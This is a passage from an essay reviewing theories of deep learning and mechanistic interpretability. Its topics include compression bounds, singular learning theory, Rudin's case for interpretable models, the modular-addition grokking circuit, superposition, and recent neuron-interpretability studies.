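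Nobody knows why the loss follows a power law. Proposed explanations include the geometry of the data, the overlap of concepts inside the network, and power laws in the tasks. Simon and colleagues say that no theory can yet reliably predict the exponents for realistic systems.

Another law concerns the curvature of the loss. In the one-weight example at the start of this report, the loss (2θ − 6)² has a curvature of 8. Each step multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − 8η, so any learning rate above 2/8 = 0.25 makes θ swing back and forth ever more widely. In a large network, the largest curvature changes during training. When every step uses the whole dataset, this curvature typically rises to about 2/η and then hovers there, which theorists call the edge of stability. They can explain that it stops rising because the swings push the weights towards flatter regions, but they have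 a weaker explanation for why it rises. The learning rate therefore affects which solution training reaches, as well as how fast, and so is another source of implicit bias.

Behaviour shared by different systems is another reason for optimism, because it may have a simple cause. For example, image generators with different designs can produce nearly identical pictures when they start from the same random noise. Separately trained networks also often have similar internal activity, though how similar they appear depends on the measure used.

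### Wilson's argument from simplicity

Wilson thinks the main puzzle about generalisation has an older and less exotic solution. Designers do not need to forbid complicated functions. They can allow them and give the learner a mild preference for simple ones, which he calls a soft inductive bias. His main example is a polynomial with a penalty that rises with each power of x:

Loss = misfit to the data + Σ γ^j wⱼ²

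where wⱼ is the coefficient of x^j and γ (gamma) is greater than 1. If γ = 2, a coefficient on x¹⁵ costs 16,384 times as much as an equal coefficient on x. The model can bend to fit almost anything, but it stays close to a straight line when a line fits. In Wilson's tests, a 15th-order polynomial with such a penalty did as well as or better than both a second-order polynomial and an unpenalised 15th-order one, whatever the amount of data.

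The bound he relies on has a short proof. Before seeing the data, give every function h a weight P(h), with the weights adding up to at most 1. For any single function, the probability that its error on new data exceeds its training error by more than ε (epsilon) is at most e^(−2nε²). Choose ε separately for each function so that this probability equals δP(h). The probabilities for all the functions then add up to at most δ, so with probability at least 1 − δ every function satisfies

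R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √[(ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

Setting the prior P(h) to about 2^(−C), where C is the size in bits of the smallest file that can store h, favours simple functions. The generalization bound then depends on the number of weights only through this compressed size. PAC-Bayes bounds extend the idea from single functions to probability distributions over functions.

For a classifier trained on the 50,000 images of CIFAR10, a file of 1,000 bits gives a gap of at most about 8 percentage points. Storing the 1.6 million weights of the Inception network from the random-label experiment at 32 bits each would give a bound of about 19, but the gap can't exceed 1, so the bound is informative only if the network can be compressed. Compression also separates real labels from random ones. Recording 50,000 random labels in ten classes takes about 166,000 bits, which puts the bound above 1. A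 network that has learned a real pattern may fit in a far smaller file.

Wilson cites an upper bound of 16.6%, at 95% confidence, on the CIFAR10 error of a model with millions of weights. He calls that fairly respectable for this benchmark. However, researchers who obtain such tight bounds for image classifiers usually change the training procedure considerably to make the model compressible, so the bounds don't apply to networks trained in the usual way.

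### Compression bounds for language models

*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) gave the first bounds that guaranteed language models would do better than guessing. It counted each document as one data point, which left so few that the models had to be compressed until they wrote ungrammatical text. Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, counted tokens instead, which gave them 1.2 trillion data points. They could then compute bounds for publicly available models without changing how they were trained, by rounding them to 2 bits per weight.

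The bounds limit the average number of bits a model needs to encode the next token. For LLaMA2 models, the limits were 4.28 bits with 7 billion weights, 4.51 with 13 billion and 6.39 with 70 billion, compared with 14.97 for random guessing. A loss of 4.28 bits is equivalent to choosing among about 19 equally likely tokens. For the smallest model, Lotfi and colleagues also guaranteed that its top guess is wrong at most 47.5% of the time.

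These guarantees concern how a model would perform if someone kept every context in the training data and drew a new next token for each. They don't cover new contexts, which are what users supply. Lotfi and colleagues reply that text can continue in many ways, so a model can't do well on the redrawn tokens just by memorizing its training data.

The bounds get looser from 7 to 70 billion weights because the file grows while the dataset stays the same size. Finzi and colleagues let the data grow with the model, as the scaling law recommends, and used a sharper inequality that accounts for how much the loss varies from token to token. The bounds for the Pythia models then improved with scale. In a typical case, the bound on the gap is about 1.8 nats per token (a nat is 1.44 bits), when the training loss is about 2 and guessing gives about 11. This is informative but loose, since measured gaps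 are tiny. Finzi and colleagues also say their analysis shows that trained models are compressible but does not explain why.

Sterkenburg and colleagues object that no theorem connects the simplicity of an individual function to generalisation. This seems too strong, because Wilson's bound is a theorem about individual functions. But its proof works for any weights P(h) fixed in advance, including weights that favour long files. This supports their reply to Wilson that compression bounds are tight only when the data happen to suit them.

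Wilson also disagrees with Simon and colleagues about where the preference for simple functions comes from. Simon and colleagues look for it in the dynamics of training. Wilson doubts that gradient descent is essential, and cites experiments in which researchers drew weights at random until a setting fitted the training data. The resulting networks generalised about as well as trained ones. He argues that simple solutions take up far more of the space of possible weights than complicated ones, so almost any search will find them. Random guessing is impractical for large models, so the experiments don't show how much training dynamics matter at that scale. Wilson also accepts that some things remain poorly understood, including how deep networks learn useful internal representations and why larger models seem to favour compressible solutions more strongly.

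### Singular learning theory

Singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed, measures complexity by the shape of the loss around a solution. Take a setting of the weights at a minimum of the loss, and consider all the nearby settings whose loss is within ε of that minimum. As ε shrinks, the volume they occupy shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ, sometimes with an extra logarithmic factor. The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient. (It has nothing to do with the λ of weight decay.)

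If the loss is an ordinary bowl in d weights, the region is about √ε wide in every direction, so λ = d/2. In many networks, the weights can change in some directions without affecting the output. In the linear network above, the loss for one mode is (s − ab)². Doubling a and halving b leaves the loss unchanged, so λ is ½ rather than 1, and the two weights count as one. A low coefficient means a solution effectively uses few weights.

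Watanabe showed that for Bayesian learning, which keeps a probability for every setting of the weights, the most probable region with n examples is roughly the one with the lowest value of

nL + λ ln n

where L is the average loss. Suppose one region has a loss of 0.10 and λ = 5, and another has a loss of 0.09 and λ = 20. Below about 14,000 examples the simpler region wins, and above that the more accurate one does. The learner switches abruptly from one kind of solution to another, as water does when it freezes.

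Researchers in developmental interpretability look for similar switches during ordinary training. Jesse Hoogland and colleagues estimated the coefficient repeatedly while training a small language model and used its plateaus to divide training into stages. The stages matched changes in what the model could do. It learned common pairs of tokens, then longer phrases, and later developed induction heads, parts of the model that continue a pattern from earlier in the text.

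The coefficient can therefore show when a network's structure changes, perhaps even when the loss curve looks smooth, but researchers had to study the model's outputs and internal parts to learn what had changed. The theory is about Bayesian learning, and nobody has shown in general that gradient descent goes through the same transitions.

### Which functions a large model learns

None of these theories yet predicts which functions a large model will learn from natural data. A scaling law might correctly forecast the 2% error of the digit network described earlier without revealing that the network recognises 7s by a smudge. A compression bound could guarantee a low error for the same network, because the rule "look for the smudge" takes very few bits to store.

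The theory of linear networks comes closer. If someone measured how strongly the smudge correlated with the label, the theory would predict that a linear network learns the smudge early. But the theory requires a list of the patterns in the data and their strengths, and nobody has one for the text of the internet. Some critics say the field needs a theory of data more than a theory of learning. Simon and colleagues answer that it needs both, and list a theory of natural data among their open problems, along with a solvable model that is deep and fully nonlinear.

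### Testing the assumptions behind interpretability tools

Simon and colleagues hope that learning mechanics can support mechanistic interpretability in the way that physics supports biology. They list four assumptions that researchers in that field often make without proof:

- Linear representation: each concept corresponds to a direction in the network's internal activity. Linear probes and sparse autoencoders look for such directions.
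- Locality: a concept or computation sits in a small subset of the network's parts. Circuit analysis depends on this.
- Sparsity: each concept matters for only a small share of inputs. Sparse autoencoders have this built into their training.
- Compositionality: complicated computations are combinations of simpler ones, so researchers can study the pieces separately.

With a theory of training, researchers could work out when each assumption should hold. The network that learned about animals and plants is a small example. In Saxe and colleagues' solution, each mode has its own direction in the hidden layer, so linear representation holds. The random starting weights set those directions, and a typical direction involves every hidden unit, so locality fails for single units. Sparsity holds only in part, because the sparrow-eagle mode is inactive for oaks and pines but the mode for common features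 responds to all four items. Compositionality holds in a simple form, because the output is the sum of the modes. A researcher could recover the modes exactly by looking for directions, but would find a confusing mixture by examining one hidden unit at a time.

Nobody can do this calculation for a large language model, and researchers have not yet agreed on a mathematical definition of the "feature" it would require. For now, interpretability researchers can mainly use the theory to test their tools on small cases with known answers before trusting them on networks they don't understand. The theory could also help explain how structures such as induction heads form, whereas interpretability researchers usually describe mechanisms only after training has produced them.

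### Objections and replies

One objection is that capable people have looked for a theory of deep learning for decades without finding one. Simon and colleagues reply that the networks worth explaining are recent, that some of the regularities became visible only as models grew in the last few years, and that experiments now take few enough resources to test ideas quickly. They add that most major sciences took decades to develop. This is reasonable, but it could be used to excuse almost any delay. Their better evidence is that theorists now make quantitative predictions that can fail. Kosson and colleagues, for example, found where the assumptions behind μP stop holding.

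Critics also say that language models are far too complicated to derive from first principles. Simon and colleagues accept that a full theory is a long way off, but they expect partial theories to be useful sooner, as the rules for scaling learning rates already are.

The most important objection for interpretability is that a theory of averages is too coarse to capture meaning. People want to know, for example, whether a model is lying or what it takes a word to mean, and no equation for the average loss describes such things. Simon and colleagues largely agree. They say that learning mechanics alone is not enough to answer questions about meaning, and note that nobody can write down a formula that tells cats from dogs by their pixels, which is why people train networks to do it. They propose a division of labour in which learning mechanics would be the physics of deep learning, mechanistic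 interpretability its biology, and the study of a model's goals and personality its psychology. On this view, interpretability researchers don't have to wait for the theory to be complete, but they also can't expect to find out from it what a particular model has learned.

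## The view that missing theory limits post-hoc explanation

Sceptics doubt that interpretability researchers can get far without a theory of deep learning. Different writers supply different parts of the sceptical case. Put together, it runs as follows:

1. To explain why a network succeeds, one has to know why what it learned from its training data carries over to new cases.
2. No theory yet supplies that knowledge.
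3. Post-hoc tools describe only the function that training produced.
4. A description of that function does not show why it carries over to new cases.
5. So post-hoc tools cannot explain why a network succeeds.

Suppose a tool shows that a network diagnoses pneumonia from a patch in the lower left of an X-ray. A doctor still doesn't know whether that patch will indicate pneumonia at another hospital.

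### Räz and Beisbart against Sullivan

Philosophers have mostly debated a related question, whether scientists can use a network to understand the world without understanding the network itself. In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, Emily Sullivan argues that they can. In her view, the main obstacle is "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting a model to the thing it represents.

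One of her examples is Thomas Schelling's simulation of segregation. Two kinds of counter sit on a grid, and any counter with more than 70% unlike neighbours moves to the nearest free square. The board ends up segregated. Nobody needs to know whether the simulation ran on a computer or with coins on a checkerboard. But to learn about real cities from it, people needed evidence that residents move for similar reasons, which came only years later.

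Sullivan then compares three networks that she considers equally opaque:

- One sorts photographs of moles into melanoma and healthy. Doctors already have extensive evidence connecting a mole's appearance to cancer, so she thinks they can learn from it.
- Another, called deep patient, predicts 78 medical problems from hospital records. It seems to rely partly on doctors' earlier decisions to order tests, so it says less about why people fall ill.
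- The third guesses sexual orientation from dating-site photographs. Given five pictures of each person, it picked out the gay person from a pair 91% of the time for men and 83% for women. Its makers took this as support for a theory about hormones before birth, although the network used cues such as grooming.

She concludes that link uncertainty, rather than opacity, accounts for how much people can learn from each network.

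The philosophers Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart reply that these cases show only that the link matters. This seems right, because comparing equally opaque cases cannot show what effect opacity has. They also reject Sullivan's analogy between a network and a climate model's routine for computing factorials. A climate scientist can ignore how the routine works because she knows what a factorial is, but nobody has comparable knowledge of the function a network has learned. Saliency maps, which display feature attributions as highlighted pixels, don't provide that knowledge, since each one covers a single image. Räz and Beisbart's main objection is that nobody can yet explain why a network predicts well, so it may be doing so for the wrong reasons.

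The two sides also use "understanding" differently. Sullivan doesn't define it, and she counts how-possibly explanations toward it, such as showing that mild preferences alone could produce segregation. Räz and Beisbart mean explanatory understanding, which requires a nearly correct account of how a phenomenon actually comes about. They accept that networks can provide weaker kinds, such as knowledge of which things go together or hints about what to investigate. In *Digging deeper with deep learning?*, Beisbart (2025) reconsiders when networks can give people explanatory understanding.

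Disagreement remains about whether scientists can establish the link without learning more about the model. Räz and Beisbart think the two tasks overlap. Sullivan's third case supports them, because her criticism of that network depends on knowing that it used grooming, which is a fact about the model.

### Rudin's case for interpretable models

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin reaches a more practical conclusion in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), without relying on the state of learning theory. She argues that for decisions such as bail or medical treatment, people should use inherently interpretable models instead of explaining black boxes, which are models too complicated or too secret for anyone to follow.

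Rudin uses "explanation" to mean a second model that imitates the first. If the imitation matched the original on every input, it could replace the original. If it matches on 90% of inputs, the user can't tell which 10% it gets wrong. Even an imitation that matches closely can misrepresent how the original makes its predictions. Suppose a model predicts rearrest from age and criminal record. Both correlate with race in American data, so an imitation could match the model's predictions well by using race, even though the model doesn't. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake with COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use. ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race.

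She also argues that interpretable models often cost no accuracy. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information about a person. An algorithm called CORELS found three rules that had similar error rates on data from Broward County, Florida. They predict an arrest within two years if the person is

- male and aged 18 to 20,
- aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or
- of any age with more than three priors.

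The longer form is also more likely to contain mistakes. If clerks have a 1% chance of getting each of the 130 answers wrong, about 73% of forms will contain an error. Rudin suggests banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. However, COMPAS is a better example of secrecy than of complexity. Rudin notes that experts designed it without machine learning and that it would probably be interpretable if its owner published it.

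Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, expects simple models to do well when outcomes are noisy, as rearrests are, because many different models then fit the data about equally well and some of them are likely to be simple. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) adds that policy-makers could use this as grounds for requiring interpretable models by default in many high-stakes decisions. Rudin accepts that complex networks dominate vision and language, where there is little such noise because a picture of a chair is always a picture of a chair. For images, Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, recommend networks with interpretable parts, such as ones that reason by comparing cases. Work on language models built to be interpretable is newer.

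Complex models have overtaken simpler ones even on tabular data. Tabular foundation models are large networks that read a table's labelled rows and predict the missing labels without further training. *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum, 2026) compared one of them, TabICLv2, with simpler methods on four collections of classification problems, using at most 1,600 training rows per problem. An explainable boosting machine (EBM) is an interpretable model that adds up separate contributions from the variables. The paper's own method, TICL³, fits a linear rule to each case.

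| Collection | Datasets | TabICLv2 | TICL³ | EBM | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-18 | 69 | 87.2% | 85.6% | 84.0% | 76.4% |
| TabArena-Lite | 38 | 88.0% | 87.7% | 86.5% | 80.6% |
| TALENT | 181 | 83.0% | 81.7% | 77.9% | 73.8% |
| BeyondArena | 98 | 83.9% | 83.3% | 82.5% | 78.0% |

The EBM trails TabICLv2 by 1.4 to 5.1 percentage points. The gap looks larger in *TabAbax* (2026) because it ranks models by Elo rating, which is based on how often a model wins, not by how much. *TabAbax* gives the best foundation model a rating of 1,957 and the best version of the EBM 1,254. On the usual Elo scale, this difference means that the leader would win on about 98% of datasets.

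These results weaken the claim that interpretability doesn't reduce accuracy. They also matter for Rudin's proposed ban, which applies only when an interpretable model performs equally well. She can reply that benchmarks use fixed datasets. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on fixed data, but reading the models exposed errors in the data and led to much better predictions. TICL³ narrows the gap, but partly by relying on an opaque foundation model to choose which past cases each linear rule should fit, and the rule's coefficients don't explain that choice.

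### Claims that the barriers are permanent

Tan and Liu (2025), in *Intrinsic Barriers to Explaining Deep Foundation Models*, argue that better tools will not make the largest networks explainable. They name three barriers. First, the models are too large for any explanation a person could follow, and using a bigger model to explain them only creates another model to explain. Second, small changes in wording can produce very different outputs. Third, nobody can trace a behaviour back through training to the examples that caused it. They conclude that trust should rest more on extensive testing and less on understanding mechanisms.

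Size alone is weak evidence for this view, because a system with many parts can have a short description. In the experiment that Simon and colleagues reproduce, for example, 200 hidden units clustered around three directions. Being unable to trace training examples makes it harder to explain how a network developed, but someone could still work out what it now computes. Sensitivity is a more serious problem, though it also weakens testing. If a small change of wording can reverse an answer, a thousand successful tests are weaker evidence about the next prompt. Tan and Liu's own example of sensitivity, that models trained on statements of the form "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A", is itself a short and useful generalisation about how such models behave.

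Cheng (2026) goes further in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, arguing that the valuable abilities of large language models (LLMs) lie in whatever human-readable rules leave out. Cheng reasons that if someone could fully explain an LLM, a set of such rules would describe its behaviour on every input. That set would amount to an expert system, the kind of program that engineers in the 1980s built by interviewing specialists and writing down their rules. But expert systems are much weaker than LLMs, so Cheng concludes that no such set of rules can exist.

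The argument generalises from the expert systems of the 1980s to every possible set of rules. Those programs were limited to what specialists could put into words, but CORELS found its rules by searching data, and researchers might extract from a network rules that no specialist could have stated. Even if no set of rules could be complete, the behaviour it missed might be trivial.

Cheng also argues that rules can't capture skills in which every variable depends continuously on the others, as when a butcher adjusts the angle of his wrist to the gap between two bones. But differential equations can describe continuous dependence in a few symbols, as Saxe and colleagues' equation does for two weights that influence each other throughout training. Cheng gets better support from a theorem he cites, that any explanation much simpler than a model must fail on some inputs. He also accepts that partial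 explanations are still useful for science and safety.

### Testing the premises

The first premise conflates the success of networks in general with the success of one network. Batterman and Woodward separate the two, and we can explain one network's success without a general theory. For example, anyone who knows how Nagarajan and Kolter's data arise can see from their linear classifier's weights why it works. Räz and Beisbart accept that such cases may exist.

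That example depends on knowing about the data as well as the weights, which supports the fourth premise. Batterman and Woodward point out that few pictures are halfway between a cat and a dog, which makes the two easier to separate, and that networks can fail on data without the structure natural images have. Nobody could discover these facts about the world by examining a network alone. A description of a function can help to explain its success only when combined with such facts.

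The second premise is still true of practical networks. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, says that scaling laws and the theory of very wide networks have predictive power, but that existing theory often can't specify in advance when a network will generalise or remain reliable. A better generalisation bound might help less than Räz and Beisbart hope. They suggest that a network with a proven guarantee would probably not rely on spurious correlations. But such guarantees normally cover only new data from the same source, so even the network that recognises 7s by a scanner smudge could have one. A theory of which cues training selects, combined with knowledge of where those cues stop working, would help more.

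The third premise fits imitation models and most feature attribution, but not circuit analysis, which can sometimes tell apart two mechanisms that give the same outputs. Rudin's objection has a similar limit. An imitation is wrong wherever it disagrees with the original, but the statement "this network relies on the smudge" can be true, and a bank could act on it, even though it leaves out nearly everything else the network does.

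People also explain systems without complete theories. Cheng notes that James Watt improved the steam engine before thermodynamics matured, and Nguyen that medicine relies on incomplete accounts of how the body works. Nguyen thinks the comparison with established sciences is limited, because scientists in those fields can usually assign a question to a level, such as the cell, while it is often unclear whether a network's behaviour comes from single neurons, interactions between layers, the training procedure or the data. A mechanic who worked out what a steam engine's valve did could also rely on that knowledge later, because the steam stayed the same, but users of a language model keep supplying new kinds of input. Nguyen says there is no universally reliable way to tell when an input is out-of-distribution.

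### Extending an explanation beyond tested cases

A narrower argument still holds. Researchers can explain how a network behaves on the kinds of input they have tested, but without a theory they have much weaker grounds for extending the explanation to other kinds of input.

Suppose the bank retrains its digit reader on clean scans, and a researcher claims that it now recognises 7s by the top bar. She tests the claim by intervening on the network for 1,000 randomly chosen scans of 7s, and it holds every time. Using ordinary statistics and no theory of deep learning, she can conclude with 95% confidence that the claim fails for fewer than 0.3% of 7s from that source. But this conclusion doesn't cover photographs of front doors, where brickwork might activate hidden units that were inactive on every scan. To extend her claim to such photographs, she would have to test them, work out how the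 relevant units respond to them, or have a theory that predicts the response.

An inherently interpretable model avoids part of this problem. The three CORELS rules work the same way for every person in every county, so they correctly explain the model's answer even on a new case. The model may still be less accurate in another county, for example if police there make arrests differently. Rudin and colleagues claim only that people who can follow a model's reasoning will more easily notice when it might not work in a new setting. With a deep network, both the explanation and the accuracy are uncertain on new kinds of input, and experiments can resolve that uncertainty only for the kinds that someone thought to try.

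## The view that trained networks can be read directly

Some interpretability researchers think they can work out how a trained network functions without a theory of how training produced it. They record what its parts do, disable some of them and work out how the rest fit together. William Harvey used a similar approach to show in 1628 that the heart pumps blood around the body, more than two centuries before biology had a good theory of how hearts came to exist. Researchers studying networks can also measure every signal and repeat every experiment exactly, which Harvey could not.

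In 2020, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues argued in *Zoom In* that researchers can find meaningful algorithms in a network's weights by studying the connections between its neurons. *Curve Detectors*, a study of neurons that respond to curved lines in images, sets out the larger hope that people could reverse-engineer the whole network if every neuron had a meaning and the connections formed meaningful circuits. It concedes that some neurons have no clear meaning, and much of the later debate is about those neurons.

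### The network that learned modular addition

The best-known complete example is a small network that Neel Nanda and four co-authors reverse-engineered in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023). The network learned addition modulo 113, in which numbers wrap around to 0 after 112, so 50 + 80 gives 17. It was trained on 30% of the 113² = 12,769 possible pairs of inputs.

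The network was a one-layer transformer, a small version of the design behind most language models. A transformer keeps a running list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. In each layer, an attention block moves information between tokens, then an MLP block, a two-layer network much like the digit reader described earlier, processes each token separately. Both blocks add their results to the residual stream. A transformer's "neurons" are usually the hidden units of its MLP blocks, and this network had 512 of them.

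The network soon fitted its training sums perfectly but did badly on sums it hadn't seen. Thousands of training steps later, its error on the unseen sums fell abruptly to almost zero. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

Nanda and colleagues noticed that the numbers representing a rose and fell in regular waves as a went from 0 to 112. Let w = 2πk/113, where k is how many times a wave repeats over that range. The network represents a as cos(wa) and sin(wa), which is a position on a circle, and does the same for b. Its attention and MLP blocks then approximate two identities from school trigonometry:

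cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

These give the position of a + b on the circle. A step of 113 goes round the circle a whole number of times, so 130 and 17 land on the same point and the network needs no separate rule for wrapping around. The output weights then give each possible answer c the score

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

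The score reaches its maximum of 1 only when c is right, but one wave separates the answers poorly. For 50 + 80 with k = 14, the right answer, 17, scores 1 and the wrong answer 25 scores 0.998. The network adds the scores from five waves, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five have equal weight, 17 totals 5 and 25 totals about 1.4.

To test whether the network used the waves in its weights, Nanda and colleagues removed parts of its activity to see what changed, a method called ablation. There are 56 possible waves, one for each value of k. Removing any one of the five found in the weights made the network's answers worse, but removing any one of the other 51 did no harm, and the network still worked with all 51 removed. A weighted sum of the five cosine scores also accounted for about 95% of the variation in the network's output scores.

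Once the researchers knew the algorithm, they could look for it at earlier stages of training. It had been developing steadily while the error on unseen sums was still high. That error fell sharply only later, as weight decay removed the weights that stored memorised answers. Taking apart the finished network first had allowed the researchers to find this steady development, which the error curve did not show.

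This example answers part of the sceptics' case. It explains, without a general theory of deep learning, why the network succeeds on sums outside its training data, since the identities hold for every a and b. But the conditions were unusually favourable. The correct function is known, anyone can check all 12,769 inputs, and mathematicians already knew that this kind of arithmetic can be done with waves.

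### Superposition

In larger networks, many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several things that seem unrelated. The most famous one, in the image classifier InceptionV1, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers could not ignore the confusing neurons. When Google DeepMind (2018) deleted neurons to see how much performance dropped, the easily interpreted ones mattered no more than the confusing ones.

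The leading explanation was superposition. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, demonstrated it in a network small enough to understand completely. The network compresses a list x of n features into m hidden units, where m is smaller than n, and then tries to recover the original list:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

W is a table of weights, b is a list of constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each feature is zero with some fixed probability and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Training minimises the squared difference between x and x′, with each feature weighted by its importance.

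Elhage and colleagues gave the network five features and two hidden units. When the features were active most of the time, the network stored the two most important and dropped the other three. When the features were rare enough, it stored all five, as directions spaced like the corners of a pentagon.

Suppose each direction has length 1. Neighbouring directions then overlap by cos 72° = 0.31 and the others by cos 144° = −0.81. If only feature 1 is active, with a value of 1, the five outputs before the final step are

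1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31

Adding a constant of −0.31 and replacing negative numbers with zero leaves only feature 1, at 0.69. With directions about 20% longer and a constant of −0.45, feature 1 comes out at almost exactly 1. A purely linear network cannot remove the unwanted values, so it gains nothing from storing extra features.

Now suppose features 1 and 3 are both fully active. The outputs before the final step are 0.19, 0.62, 0.19, −0.5 and −0.5. After that step, the network's output wrongly includes a weak feature 2 and omits features 1 and 3. Elhage and colleagues call this error interference. If each feature is active 5% of the time, two or more are active together in only about 2% of cases, so the errors are tolerable. If each is active 50% of the time, this happens in 81% of cases, and storing only two features works better.

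Someone inspecting one hidden unit of this network would find that it responds to all five features. The network represents each feature as a direction that combines both units. In a larger network with 1,000 neurons, the cosine similarity between two random directions typically has a magnitude of only about 0.03, so the network could store many more than 1,000 features with little interference between any two.

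If real networks work this way, researchers have to find the directions before they can read anything. Sparse autoencoders are one way to look for them, and they seemed to work well at first. In a one-layer language model that Anthropic studied in 2023, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, while the median sparse autoencoder feature scored 12. Later results on networks with random weights and on practical tasks were less encouraging.

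Elhage and colleagues warned that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". A polysemantic neuron is also weak evidence of superposition. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains that superposition requires more features than dimensions. If one neuron computes x + y and another computes x − y, both respond to both features, but there is no superposition because two neurons are storing only two features.

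### Cammarata's reinterpretation of the evidence

Nick Cammarata helped write *Zoom In* and now works at Goodfire, an interpretability company. He argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that he and much of the field had misread the classic examples. He presents this as a working hypothesis.

He now thinks the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review. Researchers could test this by checking whether the neuron responds to a V in a picture with neither a cat nor a car, and whether it responds less to a cat when something covers the V. The shared shape alone is weaker evidence, because people can find some similarity between most pairs of things if they look hard enough.

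Cammarata's argument about a second example is stronger. *Zoom In* described a car neuron that seemed to spread its signal across several dog neurons in the next layer. He and Chris Olah took this to mean that the network was storing the car feature in the dog neurons so that later neurons could recover it. Cammarata says that no later neuron does recover it, and that he knows of no other published circuit of this kind. In the toy model, superposition is useful only because the stored features are recovered, so without that step the example no longer supports the hypothesis.

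He also retrained InceptionV1, in which almost none of the last layer's neurons had been easy to interpret. He kept the same size and training data but added ordinary improvements in network design made since the original, and by his judgement 99–100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller versions covered broader categories, such as one neuron for cars in general where a larger network had several for different kinds of car. They did not combine more unrelated things, as they should have if networks used superposition whenever they ran short of neurons.

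This is good evidence that the confusing neurons in one influential network came from flaws in its design. It is weaker evidence about language models, which have to store far more than an image classifier does.

Cammarata proposes that most of the remaining polysemantic neurons are explained by what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron acquires new triggers during training that are close to its existing ones, then others close to those. One neuron that responded to the letters "iy" came to respond to "diy", and then to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". If neurons develop this way, knowing some of a neuron's triggers helps a researcher guess the rest, which it would not do if the triggers were packed together arbitrarily.

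A chain of associations can connect almost any two things, so to show that a neuron's triggers are related, someone would have to check that observers find such chains less often in random collections of triggers. Cammarata's best answer is that he has watched the growth happen during training. That evidence comes from a network's history, so knowing how the network arose helps in at least this case.

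He also reports a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, a language model with 32 billion weights. In the type of MLP block it uses, a neuron's activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and he counts each sign as a separate "pole". He estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, and another 7% have two related jobs. About 2–4% are not yet understood.

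Cammarata cautions that these figures depend on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations the observer includes. One neuron responds most strongly to text about the Titanic, but it also responds weakly to text about other voyages and steam engines. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The models, the tools and the standard of judgement have changed since then, so the two figures don't show how much of the improvement came from the networks.

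### Goodfire's tests on a language model

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata, tested the idea more formally in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026). They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each of its MLP blocks contains many small networks, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token.

They first asked how many neurons matter at once. For each token, they kept the most active 320 of the 4,096 neurons in a layer's chosen experts and set the other 92.2% to zero. The model's loss rose by 2.9%, which they call modest. That figure may understate the effect, because the total loss includes the unavoidable loss, E in the Chinchilla law. If E made up 80% of the total, the part that training can reduce would have risen by 14.5%.

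Tigges and colleagues then examined cases where each neuron was strongly active. They traced which earlier neurons activated it and which later ones used its output, and grouped cases with similar connections. Most neurons had a single group, or one group that accounted for nearly all of their effect. Some had several, and the researchers accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

Finally, AI agents experimented on neurons and wrote short descriptions of them, which other models had to use in three tests:

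- Detection: a model used the description to judge whether the neuron would fire in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- Simulation: a model predicted the neuron's activity token by token where the neuron was highly active. Putting the predicted values in place of the real ones recovered 73% of the restorable damage from removing the neuron.
- Writing: a model wrote new text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

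Detection against random text is the easiest of these tests. Random text rarely mentions any American state, so the description "American states" might do well for a neuron that responds only to Colorado. Passages about Utah would be a harder test. The 95% accuracy would also mean less in ordinary use. Suppose a neuron fires in one passage in a thousand, and the model is right 95% of the time both when the neuron fires and when it doesn't. In 100,000 passages, the model would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 4,995.

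The simulation figure is more informative because it measures the effect on the model. For example, if removing a neuron raises the loss by 0.010 and the best replacement the method allows could undo 0.008 of that, recovering 73% means undoing about 0.006. The writing test is the most convincing of the three, because a description has to capture something general about a neuron to help a model write new text that activates it so strongly.

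In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons describe a language model's activity as sparsely as sparse autoencoder features do, and they used neurons to trace circuits. If neurons work equally well, researchers don't need to train a second network or worry about what its approximation leaves out.

### Larger models use more neurons per token

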